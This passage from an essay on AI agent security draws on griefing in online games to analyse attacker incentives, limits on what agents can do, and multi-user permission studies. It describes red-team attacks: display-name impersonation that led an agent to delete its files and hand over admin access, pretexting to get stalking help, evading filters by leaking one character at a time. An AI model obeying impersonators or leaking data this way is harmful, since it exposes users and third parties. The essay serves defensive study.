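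In the payoff model, being caught lowers the offender's payoff. But for someone who wants attention, being caught can be part of the reward, and Walz identified himself. The Tilburg students were far less destructive when their partners could see them, but those partners could retaliate in the next round. The people on the dead-end street risked $5 and perhaps a ban from Waymo.

They also acted as a group, which seems to make destruction easier. Jeon and Mago describe research by Bauer and colleagues with more than 10,000 participants, where the share of destructive choices rose from roughly 4% to 13% when people decided in groups and nobody could trace the choice to one person. That share fell markedly when people could see each other's choices or had to justify them to the group. Members of an online community that collects jailbreaks are also harder to single out, although they compete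 for credit, which gives them a reason to sign their work.

Most clips of a misbehaving chatbot reach hardly anyone, so an attacker who wants attention has a small chance of a large reward. A 1% chance of fame worth 500 units has an expected value of 5 units, the same as the attack in the table.

### Money and data

In a game, a thief can usually take only what exists inside the game, and the company that runs the game can give it back, as with the stolen wood in Ultima Online. An agent with a payment card or a customer database can give away things that its operator can't restore. The operator may recover a payment through the bank, but it can't undo the disclosure of a medical record.

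Sanctions that would deter a prankster also fail when the prize is larger. If the value of an attack, *V*, rises from 5 to 500 and everything else stays the same, the deposit needed to deter it rises from about 13.3 to about 1,663. Hardly anyone would pay that to use a shop's assistant. An operator can do more by reducing *V*, for instance by not letting the agent make large payments at a stranger's request.

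Stolen data may also be worth very little to the thief compared with the harm it causes. A criminal might sell someone's address for a dollar, and that person might then have to move house. The operator therefore can't use the thief's profit to estimate the damage.

### Harm to people who never used the agent

In *AI chatbots are falling prey to manipulative prompts*, Mehrotra (October 2026) reported that chatbots could help stalkers spy on their victims. The study behind the story, *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* by Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues (2026), mainly examined whether chatbots give good advice to people whose partners use technology to monitor or harass them. Its 193 questions came from published research, Reddit and Quora. The researchers flagged 54 as possibly coming from abusers, including a request for spyware that works on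 a recent iPhone.

The researchers put all 193 questions to four chatbots. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 were general-purpose models, while Ruth and Aimee were products for victims of abuse by a partner. All four could assist abusers, and Ruth and Aimee answered two-thirds of the questions that might have come from an abuser. This is alarming, particularly because the US National Domestic Violence Hotline recommends Ruth. But the researchers rated only six such questions by hand for each of the two, so "two-thirds" may mean four answers. Newer models have also replaced GPT-4o and Claude 3.7.

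The "manipulative prompts" in the headline were mostly plain requests. Because the study was about victims, the researchers told GPT-4o and Claude that the person asking was a victim of abuse, and told Ruth that the devices in question belonged to the user. They kept this introduction for the questions that might have come from abusers. The study therefore gives some idea, more or less by accident, of what happens when an abuser pretends to be a victim. The lie takes one sentence, so it adds almost nothing to *C*.

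A chatbot can't easily tell when a request for a parental control app is a pretext for stalking. Prakash and colleagues point out that stalking software and parental control apps can do much the same things, and differ mainly in who has consented. Chatbots have also failed tests involving more violent requests. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that ChatGPT supplied campus maps in response to questions about school violence, although OpenAI and Google said they had introduced new models since that test.

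Harm to outsiders changes the incentives of everyone involved. A player who suffers griefing can report it, retaliate or stop paying, and the company loses money if too many people leave. A person stalked by a former partner may never learn that a chatbot helped. They have no account to complain from, and the operator may count the stalker as a satisfied customer. The chance that a victim's complaint will lead to the attacker is therefore close to zero, and so is *p* unless the operator looks for this kind of misuse itself.

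### Automated attackers

Griefing in a game usually takes time. The player who followed an Achterbosch team member around World of Warcraft to spoil his hunting had to be present throughout. Some players use bots, but attacks on an AI agent are easier to automate because the program only has to send text and read the replies. It can try thousands of variations without anyone present.

Automation makes it worthwhile to attempt attacks that almost always fail. Suppose an attack worth 5 units succeeds once in a hundred attempts, so each attempt is worth 0.05 units on average. A person who spends 1 unit of effort per attempt would be wasting their time, but a program might spend only 0.01. If each attempt also carries a 30% chance of losing an account worth 0.05, the expected loss from bans is 0.015, which leaves the attacker an average profit of 0.025 per attempt.

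If the account costs 0.5, the expected loss from bans rises to 0.15, and the attacker loses 0.11 on each attempt. The same throwaway account did nothing to deter the attacker in the table. A small charge for new accounts can therefore help against programs that need many attempts, even though it will not stop a person whose attack works the first time. The charge would stop helping if the attacker could make many attempts before the operator noticed, because each account would last much longer.

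Automation is more useful to people seeking profit than to people acting out of spite. A griefer who enjoys arguing or solving puzzles gets little fun from a program that does it for them, although a program would be ideal for someone who wants to run up an operator's bill.

### One weakness, many copies

Players share exploits just as people share jailbreaks, and a fault in a game affects everyone who plays it. But usually one company makes the game, sees the exploit in use and can fix it for everyone. With AI agents, thousands of operators may build on the same language model. A jailbreak that works on the model may work on many of their agents, and an operator may have to wait for the model's developer to fix the underlying fault.

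The stalking study offers some indirect evidence that products share weaknesses. Ruth runs on a version of Claude, and Aimee on a version of GPT. Prakash and colleagues found the same kinds of error in all four chatbots, such as recommending a virtual private network, which hides a computer's internet address, to people who already had spyware on their phone. Jailbreaks might spread less well than these mistakes in advice, because each operator adds its own instructions and filters. Still, an operator shouldn't assume that giving a model a new name and a specialist purpose removes its faults.

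When many agents share a weakness, an attacker can spread the work of finding it across all of them. An attack that takes 100 units of work to discover is not worthwhile if it brings in only 5 units from one agent. If it works on 1,000 agents, discovering it takes 0.1 units of work per agent. Once someone publishes the method, other people can use it with almost no work of their own. The attacker can also practise on one company's agent before attacking another's, so the second company may see only the final, successful attempt. Its records would then make the attack look much easier than it was.

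### Accounts under real names

Some AI deployments should deter attackers better than any game. An employee who attacks their company's agent under their own name could lose their job, which is worth far more than a character in World of Warcraft. If the job is worth 1,000 units, the attack in the table is no longer worthwhile once the chance of being caught exceeds 0.4%. A workplace agent can also keep a record of who gave each instruction.

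The experiments give this argument moderate support. Jeon and Mago report Vorlaufer's study of 480 people in rural Namibia. When participants had to tell the experimenter in person what they had decided, 15.8% destroyed someone's money, compared with 29.8% when the experimenter could identify them but the other participants could not. But the figure was 19.4% when nobody could identify them, so destruction did not rise steadily as people became harder to identify. The 15.8% is also a large share for people who had to admit their decision in person, although they had no job at stake.

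Workplaces also produce grievances. In an experiment by Grosch and Rau that Jeon and Mago describe, some people went unpaid for a task because of a discriminatory pay rule. They destroyed more of other workers' money than people did under fairer rules, even though those workers had no part in the unfairness. An employee who feels cheated may similarly harm others who use the same agent. If the agent has access to payroll or customers' files, the employee could also do far more damage than in a game.

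A real name deters only the person it belongs to. An outsider who uses prompt injection has no account to lose, and the attack may be recorded under the name of the employee the agent was working for. If the company relies on that name to decide whom to punish, the attacker can also get an innocent person into trouble.

Real names and a reliable record probably deter ordinary mischief among colleagues better than the deterrents in most games do. They are much less effective against an employee who has resigned but still has a working account.

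## Limiting what users can make the agent do

A former employee whose account still works may not fear any sanction, but can still do only what the agent allows. An affordance is anything a system lets its users do, whether or not its designers intended it. Removing a harmful affordance works against every attacker, however little they have to lose. Game designers have removed many, but players kept finding other ways to do the same harm, and the removals often took something away from players who had done nothing wrong.

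### Theft and killing in Habitat

Lucasfilm's Habitat was a graphical online world of the late 1980s, played on the Commodore 64 home computer, in which players controlled cartoon figures called avatars. The designers gave avatars guns because they wanted players to affect one another in ways that required moral choices (Morningstar and Farmer, 1990, *The Lessons of Lucasfilm's Habitat*). Avatars could also snatch objects from each other's hands. An avatar that died was sent home and lost whatever it was carrying.

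Players were soon robbing each other and shooting people in their own homes. The designers changed the system so that theft and gunfire worked only outside the city, which Farmer (1988), in *Habitat Anecdotes*, calls the easy decision. One player then took to shooting people at random in the wilderness, and the designers polled everyone about it. Half called murder a crime and half called it part of the fun. (The 1990 paper puts the poll first and presents the city limit as a compromise between the two camps. Farmer wrote the earlier account soon after the tests, so its order is probably right.)

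The city limit didn't end theft in the city. An object a player put on the ground had no owner, so anyone could pick it up. A Greek Orthodox minister opened a church in Habitat. Its members renounced stealing and violence, but thieves took the flowers whenever he decorated it. Farmer eventually put a lock on the church door.

Then a vending machine in a dungeon began selling magic wands that teleported other avatars away. They cost 1,000 tokens, or ten days' worth of every player's login bonus. Thieves travelled as ghosts, waited for someone to put their belongings down, reappeared, sent the owner away with the wand and took everything. Neither the wands nor the rule about objects on the ground had been so harmful on its own. Farmer limited the wands' magic, and many players were outraged, because some of them had been using the wands to rescue people who were lost. The limit affected both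 thieves and rescuers because they used the same function.

### A second world without killing

Ultima Online, which opened in 1997, let players kill and rob one another across most of its world. Koster, who led its design, told The Escapist that the work often felt like "long days of taking out things" that players had used to hurt each other. He resisted a general ban because he thought it would trade players' self-determination for security. Instead, he tried penalties and a reputation system.

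After he left, the company took the other course and in 2000 added Trammel, a copy of the world where players could fight only if both agreed. The original world, now called Felucca, stayed as dangerous as before, and most players moved out of it.

Gordon Walton, the executive producer responsible for Trammel, described its results about fifteen years later in a post on the forums of Crowfall, another online game. Ultima Online had been losing more than 70% of its new players within 60 days, according to MMO Fallout's *Ultima Online*, and Trammel doubled the number of subscribers. Walton wrote that the game kept far more newcomers than it lost killers (quoted in Engadget's *Crowfall's Gordon Walton on how Trammel impacted classic Ultima Online*, 2015).

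The killers now had only each other to attack, and they disliked it. Walton said they had lost their "sheep to shear". He thought the more serious problem was that the game became less intense and lost some of its "realness" for everybody, including people who never wanted to fight. Trammel also came too late to win back most of the hundreds of thousands of players who had quit because of the killing. Only about 5% of former customers came back to try the new version, and very few of them stayed.

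These figures are one executive's recollection of his own decision. Every subscription game loses many newcomers, so killing can't explain the whole 70%, and other changes may have contributed to the doubling. But Koster, who had opposed such a measure, agrees about the damage that came before it. In *The neverending griefing discussion*, he repeats his verdict that tightening the rules slowly over two years lost the game many hundreds of thousands of players. He still believes those rules were gradually reducing the attacks, but even if he is right, most of the victims left before they could see whether the rules would work.

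EverQuest, a competitor, avoided the problem by largely preventing players from killing one another, and it quickly attracted more players than Ultima Online. *Column 2 Hat*, an essay on the history of these games, accepts that too many killers will drive players out of a game but calls EverQuest's answer a short-term solution. More than twenty years later, large online games still normally require players to consent to fighting each other, so that prediction has not held up.

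### Why restrictions leak

Koster's dislike of such bans came from his years running text-based games, where many administrators used a player-killing switch, a setting that controls whether other players can attack a character. *A Philosophical Statement on Playerkilling* describes how players got round it. Someone who couldn't attack a rival would heal the monster the rival was fighting. Others cast spells that affected everyone nearby and took away a rival's advantage, or casually dropped healing potions beside a friend in the middle of a fight. The switch disabled one command, so players used others to get much the same result. Administrators then spent their time on loud arguments about which of these acts broke the rules.

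Koster expected the arguments to make switches too expensive for a large game, and admits that EverQuest proved him wrong. A restriction can be useful even if players find ways around it. Healing the monster someone is fighting is a slower and less certain way to kill them than stabbing them, so the switch still made it harder to attack other players.

Speech is harder to restrict than combat. In Habitat Chronicles' *The Untold History of Toontown's SpeedChat* (2007), Farmer recalls advising Disney in 1996 on a planned online world for children called HercWorld. Disney's standard was that nobody would harass a child there, even if the child didn't notice. Somebody suggested letting children build sentences from a list of safe words, but Disney's project manager had already seen this fail at KA-Worlds, an earlier project to link children in hospital. The team there had spent several weeks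 building menus of ordinary grammar and harmless nouns. Within minutes, the first 14-year-old boy to try them had used only approved words to write an obscene sentence about a giraffe and a bunny.

HercWorld never opened. In 2002 Disney tried a stricter method, SpeedChat, in its online game Toontown. Players chose whole sentences from menus, so they couldn't combine words themselves. With a parent's permission, children who wanted to chat freely could swap secret codes, which Disney expected them to do in person, on the playground. The method depended on players being unable to pass codes inside the game.

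Toontown then gave its players houses and furniture. A player would invite another home and arrange the furniture in the shape of a digit, such as a 4. The visitor wrote it down and chose "Okay" from the menu, and the host formed the next digit. Farmer had warned Disney about this in the HercWorld meeting. When a designer mentioned that children would be able to push blocks around, he pointed out that they would use the blocks to spell.

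SpeedChat still worked better than the safe words. Passing a code with furniture took patience and two willing players, so nobody could use the method to shout abuse at a passer-by. But the codes were short, and once two players had shared one, they could say anything to each other. An adult who persuaded a child to cooperate would have bypassed the whole system. For an operator, slowing a leak therefore helps less when the secret is short, because an agent that reveals one character at a time can still give away a password in a few minutes.

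### A procedure for an agent

Users can give a language model any sentence they like, so it has the same problem as KA-Worlds, but with an unlimited vocabulary. A word filter will miss some attacks, including politely worded ones. An operator can get more reliable protection by limiting what the agent can do after a user has persuaded the model.

The operator first lists every tool the agent can use and every audience its output can reach. The list should include plain replies, because an agent with no tools can still reveal an address or make a promise. For each entry, the operator assumes an attacker fully controls the agent, then writes down the worst damage the attacker could do and whether anyone could undo it. Pairs of tools are worth checking the same way, since Habitat's thieves needed both the wand and an unguarded object.

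The operator has five main choices for each action. It can remove the action, which suits anything dangerous that few customers need. It can cap the amount involved or the number of times a user can request the action. It can delay the action so that someone has time to object, or require a staff member to approve it. It can also show the output only to the person who asked for it or to a staff member.

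Limits are also harder to get around when the operator enforces them outside the agent's model. Habitat's designers had a rule that the central computer must never trust what a player's computer reported, because players could alter their own copy of the program. The designers broke the rule in a few places where they thought cheating would be harmless, and players cheated in those places. Operators should treat an agent's model with the same distrust. An attacker can try to argue the model out of a written instruction that forbids refunds above $50, but even a persuaded model can't issue a larger refund if the payment system rejects it.

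The table applies the procedure to a customer-service agent at an imaginary shop that gets 100 refund requests a day, worth $3,000 in total. The amounts are illustrative.

| Action | Who receives the result | Worst damage | Can the shop undo it? | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer questions about an order | The customer | A stalker learns someone's address | No | Make private: show orders only to the signed-in account holder, and never the full address |
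| Explain the refund policy | The customer | A false promise that the shop must honour or break | Partly, with an apology and money | Cap: quote approved text only |
| Refund up to $50 to the card that paid | The customer | A dishonest customer keeps both the goods and the money | Sometimes | Cap: $100 per customer in 30 days, and $5,000 a day for all customers together |
| Refund more than $50 to the card that paid | The customer | The same, but larger | Sometimes | Require approval |
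| Refund to a different card | Possibly a thief | A customer's refund goes to someone else | Rarely | Remove |
| Change a delivery address | Possibly a thief | A stolen parcel | Only before dispatch | Delay: hold the parcel for 24 hours and notify the customer's existing email address |
| Write to someone who isn't a customer | A stranger | Harassment in the shop's name | No | Remove |
| Answer complaints on social media | The public | An insult in the shop's name | No, because people keep copies | Make private: save a draft for staff to publish |

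The shop needs both caps on small refunds, the daily total and the limit per customer. Without any cap, the worst loss is roughly the size of each refund, times the number per hour, times the hours before somebody notices. A program that got a $50 refund every six seconds would take $30,000 an hour, or $240,000 in an eight-hour night. The daily total limits that loss to $5,000. With only the limit per customer, an attacker with 2,400 accounts could still take the full $240,000. With only the daily total, one customer could use all of it. The payment system should also check that the refunds on an order never add up to more than the customer paid, or someone could buy an item for $20 and claim $100.

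Customers may also try to split a large claim into small refunds. Someone who wanted $200 without approval could ask for $50 four times, but would reach the personal limit after the second refund. If the daily limit resets automatically at midnight, an attack that begins on Friday and goes unnoticed until Monday could cost $15,000, so a person should check the refunds before each reset.

A limit on total payouts would have contained a fault in the online game Habitat. Two vending machines sold dolls for 75 tokens and crystal balls for 18,000, while pawn machines bought them back for 100 and 30,000. Some players noticed and spent a night carrying goods across town. At least three finished with between 100,000 and 500,000 tokens, and the game's money supply rose fivefold. The pawn machines worked normally in every sale, so checking each sale individually would have found nothing wrong.

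But a shared limit gives griefers something new to attack. Fifty accounts that each claimed $100 would exhaust the shop's $5,000 daily limit, leaving nothing for honest customers. Requests above the limit should therefore go to staff instead of failing. The attack would still waste some staff time, but honest customers would get their money.

Approval takes little time when few requests need it. If 15 of the 100 daily requests exceed $50 and each takes four minutes to check, checking those 15 takes an hour. Checking all 100 would take six hours and 40 minutes, and a reviewer who approves nearly everything will probably stop reading carefully.

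### Tay

On 23 March 2016, Microsoft put Tay, an experimental chatbot that wrote like a teenager, on Twitter, where anyone could talk to it. Tay would repeat a sentence if a user asked it to, and people used this to make it post racist and antisemitic sentences under its own name. It also produced some offensive replies without being told what to say. Microsoft took Tay offline within a day. In the company's apology, Peter Lee of Microsoft Research wrote that Microsoft had prepared for many types of abuse but had overlooked this particular attack.

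Repeating a user's sentence is almost harmless in a private conversation, where only that user reads it, but on a public account it let strangers publish in Microsoft's name. A designer who listed "repeat what the user says" next to "everyone on Twitter" would have had a good chance of noticing the problem. Making the replies private would have prevented most of the damage without improving the model.

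### Grok's image editing

Ten years later, X made a similar mistake with much worse consequences. In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network could ask Grok, xAI's chatbot, to alter photographs of real people, and Grok would post the result in public. Many used it to undress women and children. At its peak, Grok produced thousands of these images an hour, according to Bloomberg's *Grok’s Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (2026). Social Media Today cites an estimate from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, of 190 sexualised images a minute at one stage, or 11,400 an hour. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) puts the number of images of child sexual abuse at 23,000 or more. A single request gave a harasser both the picture and an audience for it, which was likely to include the victim.

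On 9 January 2026, xAI restricted image generation to paying subscribers because, as Fortune (2026) explains, people who had given their card details would be easier to identify. This was an attempt to give attackers more to lose, but anyone willing to pay could still generate images. TechSpot found that the restriction stopped free users from making requests in public replies to Grok, though they could still edit images on X's desktop site or by pressing and holding a picture in the app. The separate Grok app hadn't changed.

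On 14 January, X said it had stopped the Grok account from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes, and that this time the restriction also covered subscribers. According to the statement in DW, it would also block users from generating such images on X in places where they were illegal. The next day, staff at The Verge could still make the edits. Paul Bouchaud of AI Forensics, a non-profit research group, said that Grok's own website would produce nudity that Grok on X would not (Matthews, 2026). PBS also reported that the stand-alone app, Grok Imagine, was still generating explicit images.

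Reuters ran the most careful test, reported in the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*. Nine reporters uploaded clothed photographs of themselves and each other, and asked the Grok chatbot to put the people in sexual or humiliating poses. They often added that the person hadn't consented. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests in mid-January and 29 of 43 at the end of the month. The rate fell from 82% to 67%, but with so few requests the difference could easily be chance. In 17 of the 45 requests Grok complied with in mid-January, the reporters had said they would use the picture to degrade the person. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused identical or nearly identical requests.

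Reuters also found that Grok's public account was no longer producing its earlier flood of images. The restriction therefore held fairly well for the audience that had caused the scandal, and poorly elsewhere. In June, an investigation by Wired found that Grok was still generating deepfake nudes, according to Social Media Today. Some leakage was perhaps unavoidable, but Grok leaked much more than it had to. The reporters made plain requests, with no tricks, and three rival products turned them down. (The test can't show how those products would have coped with a determined attacker.)

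Making output private was also a weaker remedy for Grok than it would have been for Tay. If Tay's replies had been private, its victims would not have seen them. But someone who gets a humiliating picture of a colleague in a private chat can post it anywhere, and the colleague suffers just as much, so an operator can keep such an image from spreading only by not producing it.

X apparently failed at the listing stage too. European law requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services, but Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual reports had mentioned Grok as a possible risk. One report classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". The European Commission and Ofcom, the British regulator, still have open investigations. Ofcom narrowed its investigation in October to X's duties on illegal content (*Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*,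 2026).

### Actions that nobody can undo

Designers of online games could recover from some of their mistakes by reversing the results. Farmer writes that a Habitat operator could create or eliminate a bank account with one stroke of the keyboard. Game companies also save copies of their worlds, and after a serious fault they can restore the copy from the night before. This takes back everything the thieves stole, although honest players lose a day's progress and complain about it. Companies can do this because the whole game world is in their database.

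An agent's operator has a database too, but it holds only a record of what the agent did. If the shop restored yesterday's copy, the emails would still be in people's inboxes and the refunds in their accounts. Restoring it could even make things worse, because the shop's records would no longer show last night's refunds and the agent might pay them again. The operator therefore needs to keep records of payments and messages separate from any data it may want to restore.

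Some of an agent's actions are as reversible as those in a game. If the agent edits or deletes files in a system the operator controls, the operator can easily save a copy before each change and use it to undo the damage. Publishing something or disclosing a private record usually can't be undone. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reports that xAI removed the links Wired had found after Wired's investigation. This could not remove copies that people had already saved. Tay's worst posts also survived as screenshots.

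Delaying an irreversible action can give people time to cancel it. For example, an agent could wait ten minutes before sending an email. But a delay only helps if somebody who might object knows about the action. This is why the shop in the table writes to the customer's existing email address when someone changes where a parcel will go. Without that message, a thief who changed the delivery address would still get the parcel, only a day later.

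### The usefulness lost

The shop's limits mainly burden honest people. About 15 customers a day have to wait for a member of staff. The agent can't give a refund to someone whose card has expired or who wants to return a present. These customers are in the same position as the Habitat players who had used their wands for rescues. The operator should count such cases, because they are easier to overlook than a dramatic theft.

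Restricting an agent involves little of the loss that Walton regretted most. Danger was part of what made Ultima Online exciting, even for many people who feared it, but a shop's assistant is no more enjoyable to use because another customer might rob you through it. Removing dangerous affordances from an agent with a narrow job should therefore sacrifice less than it did in games, and the operator can be stricter than Koster wanted to be.

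A general-purpose assistant is harder to limit, because people value it for tasks its designers never thought of, and a short list of permitted actions would remove much of the reason to have one. Koster complains that online worlds have pursued safety by removing even the ability to interact, and an assistant that could never write to anyone would have a similar problem. Habitat's city limit and Trammel suggest a better approach, restricting an action in some places and allowing it in others. The assistant could edit the user's own drafts and files without asking, as long as it keeps saved copies, but would need approval to send, pay or publish. It could still do nearly everything, and would interrupt the user only where a mistake would be permanent.

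The two games also suggest that it is safer to launch with limits that are too tight than too loose. Habitat's players were angry when the designers weakened a wand they already owned, and Ultima Online's former customers mostly stayed away even after the danger had gone. An operator that starts with a $50 limit and raises it after three months of clean records is unlikely to get complaints, while one that starts at $500 and cuts it after a theft will have lost the money and will also annoy its honest customers.

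## Deciding whose instructions count when people share an agent

A rule that refers large refund requests to staff works only if the system can tell who the staff are. Online games dealt with much of this problem long ago. The company's servers decide what has happened in the game, and powers belong to accounts, so players can't gain them by claiming to have them. Agents need both practices. One user's words can also change what an agent does for another user, a weakness that games mostly lack.

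### Powers that belong to accounts

Morningstar and Farmer explain that Habitat's rule against trusting players' computers prevented combat that depended on joystick skill, because the player's own machine would have had to report whether a shot had hit. QuantumLink, the online service that hosted Habitat, had warned them that some of its customers already tampered with its software.

Later games handle permissions in much the same way. In World of Warcraft, the leader of a guild (a lasting group of players) gives each member a rank, which determines what that member can take from the guild's shared bank. Typing "the leader said I could have it" in chat doesn't change what a player can take, because the server checks only the rank.

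Habitat also had a power that worked for whoever held a particular object. Staff played two villains, Death and The Shadow, whose special guns killed in one shot instead of the usual 12. One evening some players unexpectedly killed Death, and one of them ran off with the gun. The staff had to pay a ransom of 10,000 tokens to get it back. An agent that obeys anyone who knows a secret phrase has the same fault, and copying a phrase is easier than stealing the gun was.

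On a chat service such as Discord, each message carries a fixed account number and a display name that the sender can change. The operator's software can look up the account number in a list of roles before the language model receives the message. A sender who writes "I'm the administrator" may be telling the truth, but the claim isn't proof, because anyone can type it.

### Twenty researchers against six agents

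In *Agents of Chaos* (February 2026), Shapira, Wendler and colleagues tested what happens when an agent has to judge such claims itself. They gave six agents email accounts, access to Discord, lasting memory and a shell for running commands on their own virtual machines. Each agent had an owner. Over two weeks, 20 AI researchers used the agents and tried to break them. The paper presents eleven case studies and describes five attempts that didn't go as the researchers had expected.

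In one case, a researcher complained to an agent called Ash, which he did not own, about a lost email. After he blamed Ash and said he was short of time, Ash sent him a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to him, and then the text of nine. Ash treated the complaint as a technical fault to repair, and nothing in the system checked whether he had any right to the emails.

Another agent, Jarvis, refused to give a stranger the Social Security number in one of its owner's emails. When the stranger asked for the whole email instead, Jarvis gave them the unredacted text, including the number, a bank account and medical details. An access rule has to protect the information however someone asks for it.

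In the most damaging case, a researcher changed their display name to match that of Ash's owner, Chris. In the channel where the researcher and Ash had already been talking, Ash noticed that the account number hadn't changed, and refused. The researcher then opened a new private channel, where Ash had no earlier messages to compare, and Ash accepted the display name as proof of identity. It deleted its memory and configuration files and handed over administrative access. After the two weeks ended, a researcher used the same impersonation to make Ash email a fabricated accusation to its contacts.

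Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's permanent account number into the agent's instructions. That would have helped in the new channel, but the model would still have to compare the sender's number with the owner's every time. As with the refund limits, it is safer to have ordinary code do this before the model runs.

The agents also resisted many attacks. One refused instructions hidden in encoded text, in a picture and in fake system settings. It rejected more than 14 variations of the fake settings and replied that "fake authority tags don't grant authority". Jarvis, which had leaked the email, refused to alter the stored copy, even when the researcher argued that it had access to the storage for that purpose.

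Two other agents, Doug and Mira, received an email from someone who claimed to be their owner, Andy, and said an impostor had taken over Andy's accounts. Both refused to cooperate, then asked Andy's Discord account whether it was still Andy. This check would have been useless if the story were true, because the impostor would have answered. Their caution also meant that an owner who really had lost an account would have no way back in.

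The agents generally handled requests well when they looked like attacks and badly when they looked like office work. The choice of model doesn't fully explain this. Jarvis leaked information in some cases and refused in others, and Mira moved a file for a researcher when Doug, which ran on the same model, would not. Shapira and colleagues argue that such agents have no reliable way to tell an owner from anyone else, and tend to satisfy whoever is most urgent, recent or forceful.

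The study shows that these failures can happen, but not how often. The researchers looked for single successes and did not record every failed attempt, and several researchers had tried to impersonate the owner before anyone succeeded. According to the security advice for OpenClaw, the software that ran the agents, it isn't meant for several users, and untrusted people shouldn't be able to message an agent directly. The researchers ignored this advice. A careful operator would have avoided some of these failures, but adding an agent to a group chat is easy, and an operator in a hurry might make the same choices the researchers did.

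### Weights and rules

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, describe formally what a shared agent should do. It should choose the action *a* that makes

Σᵢ *wᵢ* × *Uᵢ*(*a*; *Cᵢ*, *pᵢ*)

as large as possible, provided that *a* belongs to *F*(*C*ₛₕₐᵣₑ, Π). The agent adds up the benefits to everyone and takes the best action that the rules allow. Some letters have different meanings here from those in the model of attackers' incentives.

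| Symbol | Meaning | Example in a group chat |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | An action: a reply, a use of a tool or a disclosure | Naming the person who reported a post |
| *i* | One of the users; Σᵢ adds up the results for all of them | A member called Ana |
| *wᵢ* | The priority of user *i*, which somebody outside the agent sets | 1 for every member |
| *Uᵢ* | How well the action serves user *i*, including their privacy | −20 if the action exposes Ana |
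| *Cᵢ* | What is private to user *i* | Ana's report |
| *pᵢ* | The authority of user *i* | Member |
| *C*ₛₕₐᵣₑ | What the agent may treat as shared | The chat's public messages |
| Π | The policy: who outranks whom, and who may see what | Only moderators see reports |
| *F* | All the actions that the policy permits | Every reply that leaves Ana's name out |

The policy has two kinds of hard rule. Under precedence rules, the agent can't favour a junior person's request over a conflicting one from someone with more authority. Under access rules, it can reveal private information only to people the policy authorises.

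These have to be rules because, under a weighted sum, small gains to many people can outweigh a large loss to one. Suppose that 30 members would each gain 1 unit from learning who reported a post, and Ana, who reported it, would lose 20. With equal weights the total is 30 − 20 = 10, so an agent that maximises the sum would expose Ana. An access rule removes that action from *F*, even if 3,000 people want the name.

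Yang and colleagues built a test called Muses-Bench around the formula and ran 26 models on it. They fixed the weights and rules in advance, so the test measures whether models obey a policy, not whether the policy is wise. In the access test, the agent guards a secret, such as a salary database, and has a list of who may see it. The list doesn't depend on rank, so a chief executive isn't automatically on it. Other language models play the users, some of whom falsely claim authorisation, apply pressure or adopt a role.

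Claude Sonnet 5 scored 99.7 out of 100 for privacy in the first round of conversation and 91.1 by the tenth. By then it had leaked the secret to about 9% of the unauthorised users or approved their access. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 99.9 for privacy but only 60.4 for usefulness to authorised users, failing about four in ten of them. It would still score well in a test that contained only attackers. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, scored 98.1 for privacy and 92.9 for usefulness, which suggests that the two aims are compatible.

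GPT-5.6-Sol also did worse when users' instructions conflicted, carrying out 86.8% of requirements compared with 94.2% when users agreed. When Yang and colleagues gave the highest authority to people with junior job titles, Claude Sonnet 4.5 became 6.7 points less accurate, although the instructions said that titles didn't matter. Three other models were unaffected. An impressive title can therefore give someone slightly more influence over some models, even if they don't use it to claim authority.

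The presence of other people also mattered, but its effect differed between models. Claude Sonnet 4.5's privacy score fell by about 20 points over a conversation with several users and by about 7 when it faced the same attacker alone. GPT-5.2 leaked nothing in group conversations but leaked in 32% of conversations alone with the attacker. An operator therefore has to test group chats and private messages separately.

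### Harness-MU

In *Harness-MU*, Fan, Nie and Dai (2026) move most of these decisions out of the language model. They argue that who may see a secret is a fixed fact, so software should enforce it instead of relying on a model to remember it. Their system has four parts.

The first, the Gatekeeper, is ordinary code. Before the conversation starts, it looks up each user in the operator's policy and records their authority and what they may see. The Mediator then uses a language model to write a short plan for each user, such as "grant" or "refuse but help". The model receives the permissions as fixed and is instructed not to change them.

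Next, a separate Worker answers each user. A Worker is a fresh call to the language model that contains only that user's request and history, the shared material and the plan, so an attacker's messages never enter another user's conversation. Finally, the ComplianceChecker, also code, searches every reply for protected text. If it finds any in a reply to someone without permission, it substitutes a standard refusal. In instruction-following tasks, it also checks whether the answer meets the stated requirements and sends failures back for revision.

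Fan and colleagues tested the system on Muses-Bench with four models. The scores below are out of 100.

| Model | Privacy without Harness-MU | Privacy with it | Usefulness without it | Usefulness with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 92.6 | 100 | 59.7 | 98.9 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 100 | 100 | 71.5 | 99.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.0 | 100 | 69.7 | 99.1 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 99.5 | 100 | 25.7 | 58.9 |

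The gains in usefulness are more impressive. A Worker that answers one authorised person has no attacker in the conversation to make it more cautious. GPT-4.1 nano, a small model, also improved from 42.2% to 91.2% at following compatible instructions. Its first drafts already scored 83.2%, so most of the gain came before any revision. The revision step also used the same checks that graded the final answers, which gave it an advantage.

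The perfect privacy scores are weaker evidence than they seem. The test counts a leak when a reply contains the protected text, and the ComplianceChecker deletes replies that contain it. Neither would detect a password that the agent spelled out one letter at a time, which is roughly how children in Toontown used furniture to pass their codes. The ComplianceChecker also needs a list of every secret in advance, which is feasible for passwords but not for everything a member might confide. The scores also come from tests in which a single model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, played every attacker.

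Before the ComplianceChecker intervened, 6.8% of the DeepSeek outputs still leaked secrets. A Worker can't leak a secret it never received, so some Workers apparently had secrets that their users weren't entitled to. Withholding those secrets from the Workers would be safer than searching the outputs for them afterwards. It would also save money, since the system already uses far more text than a single agent. Despite the extra text, the whole process took 11% less time in the DeepSeek test because the Workers run at the same time.

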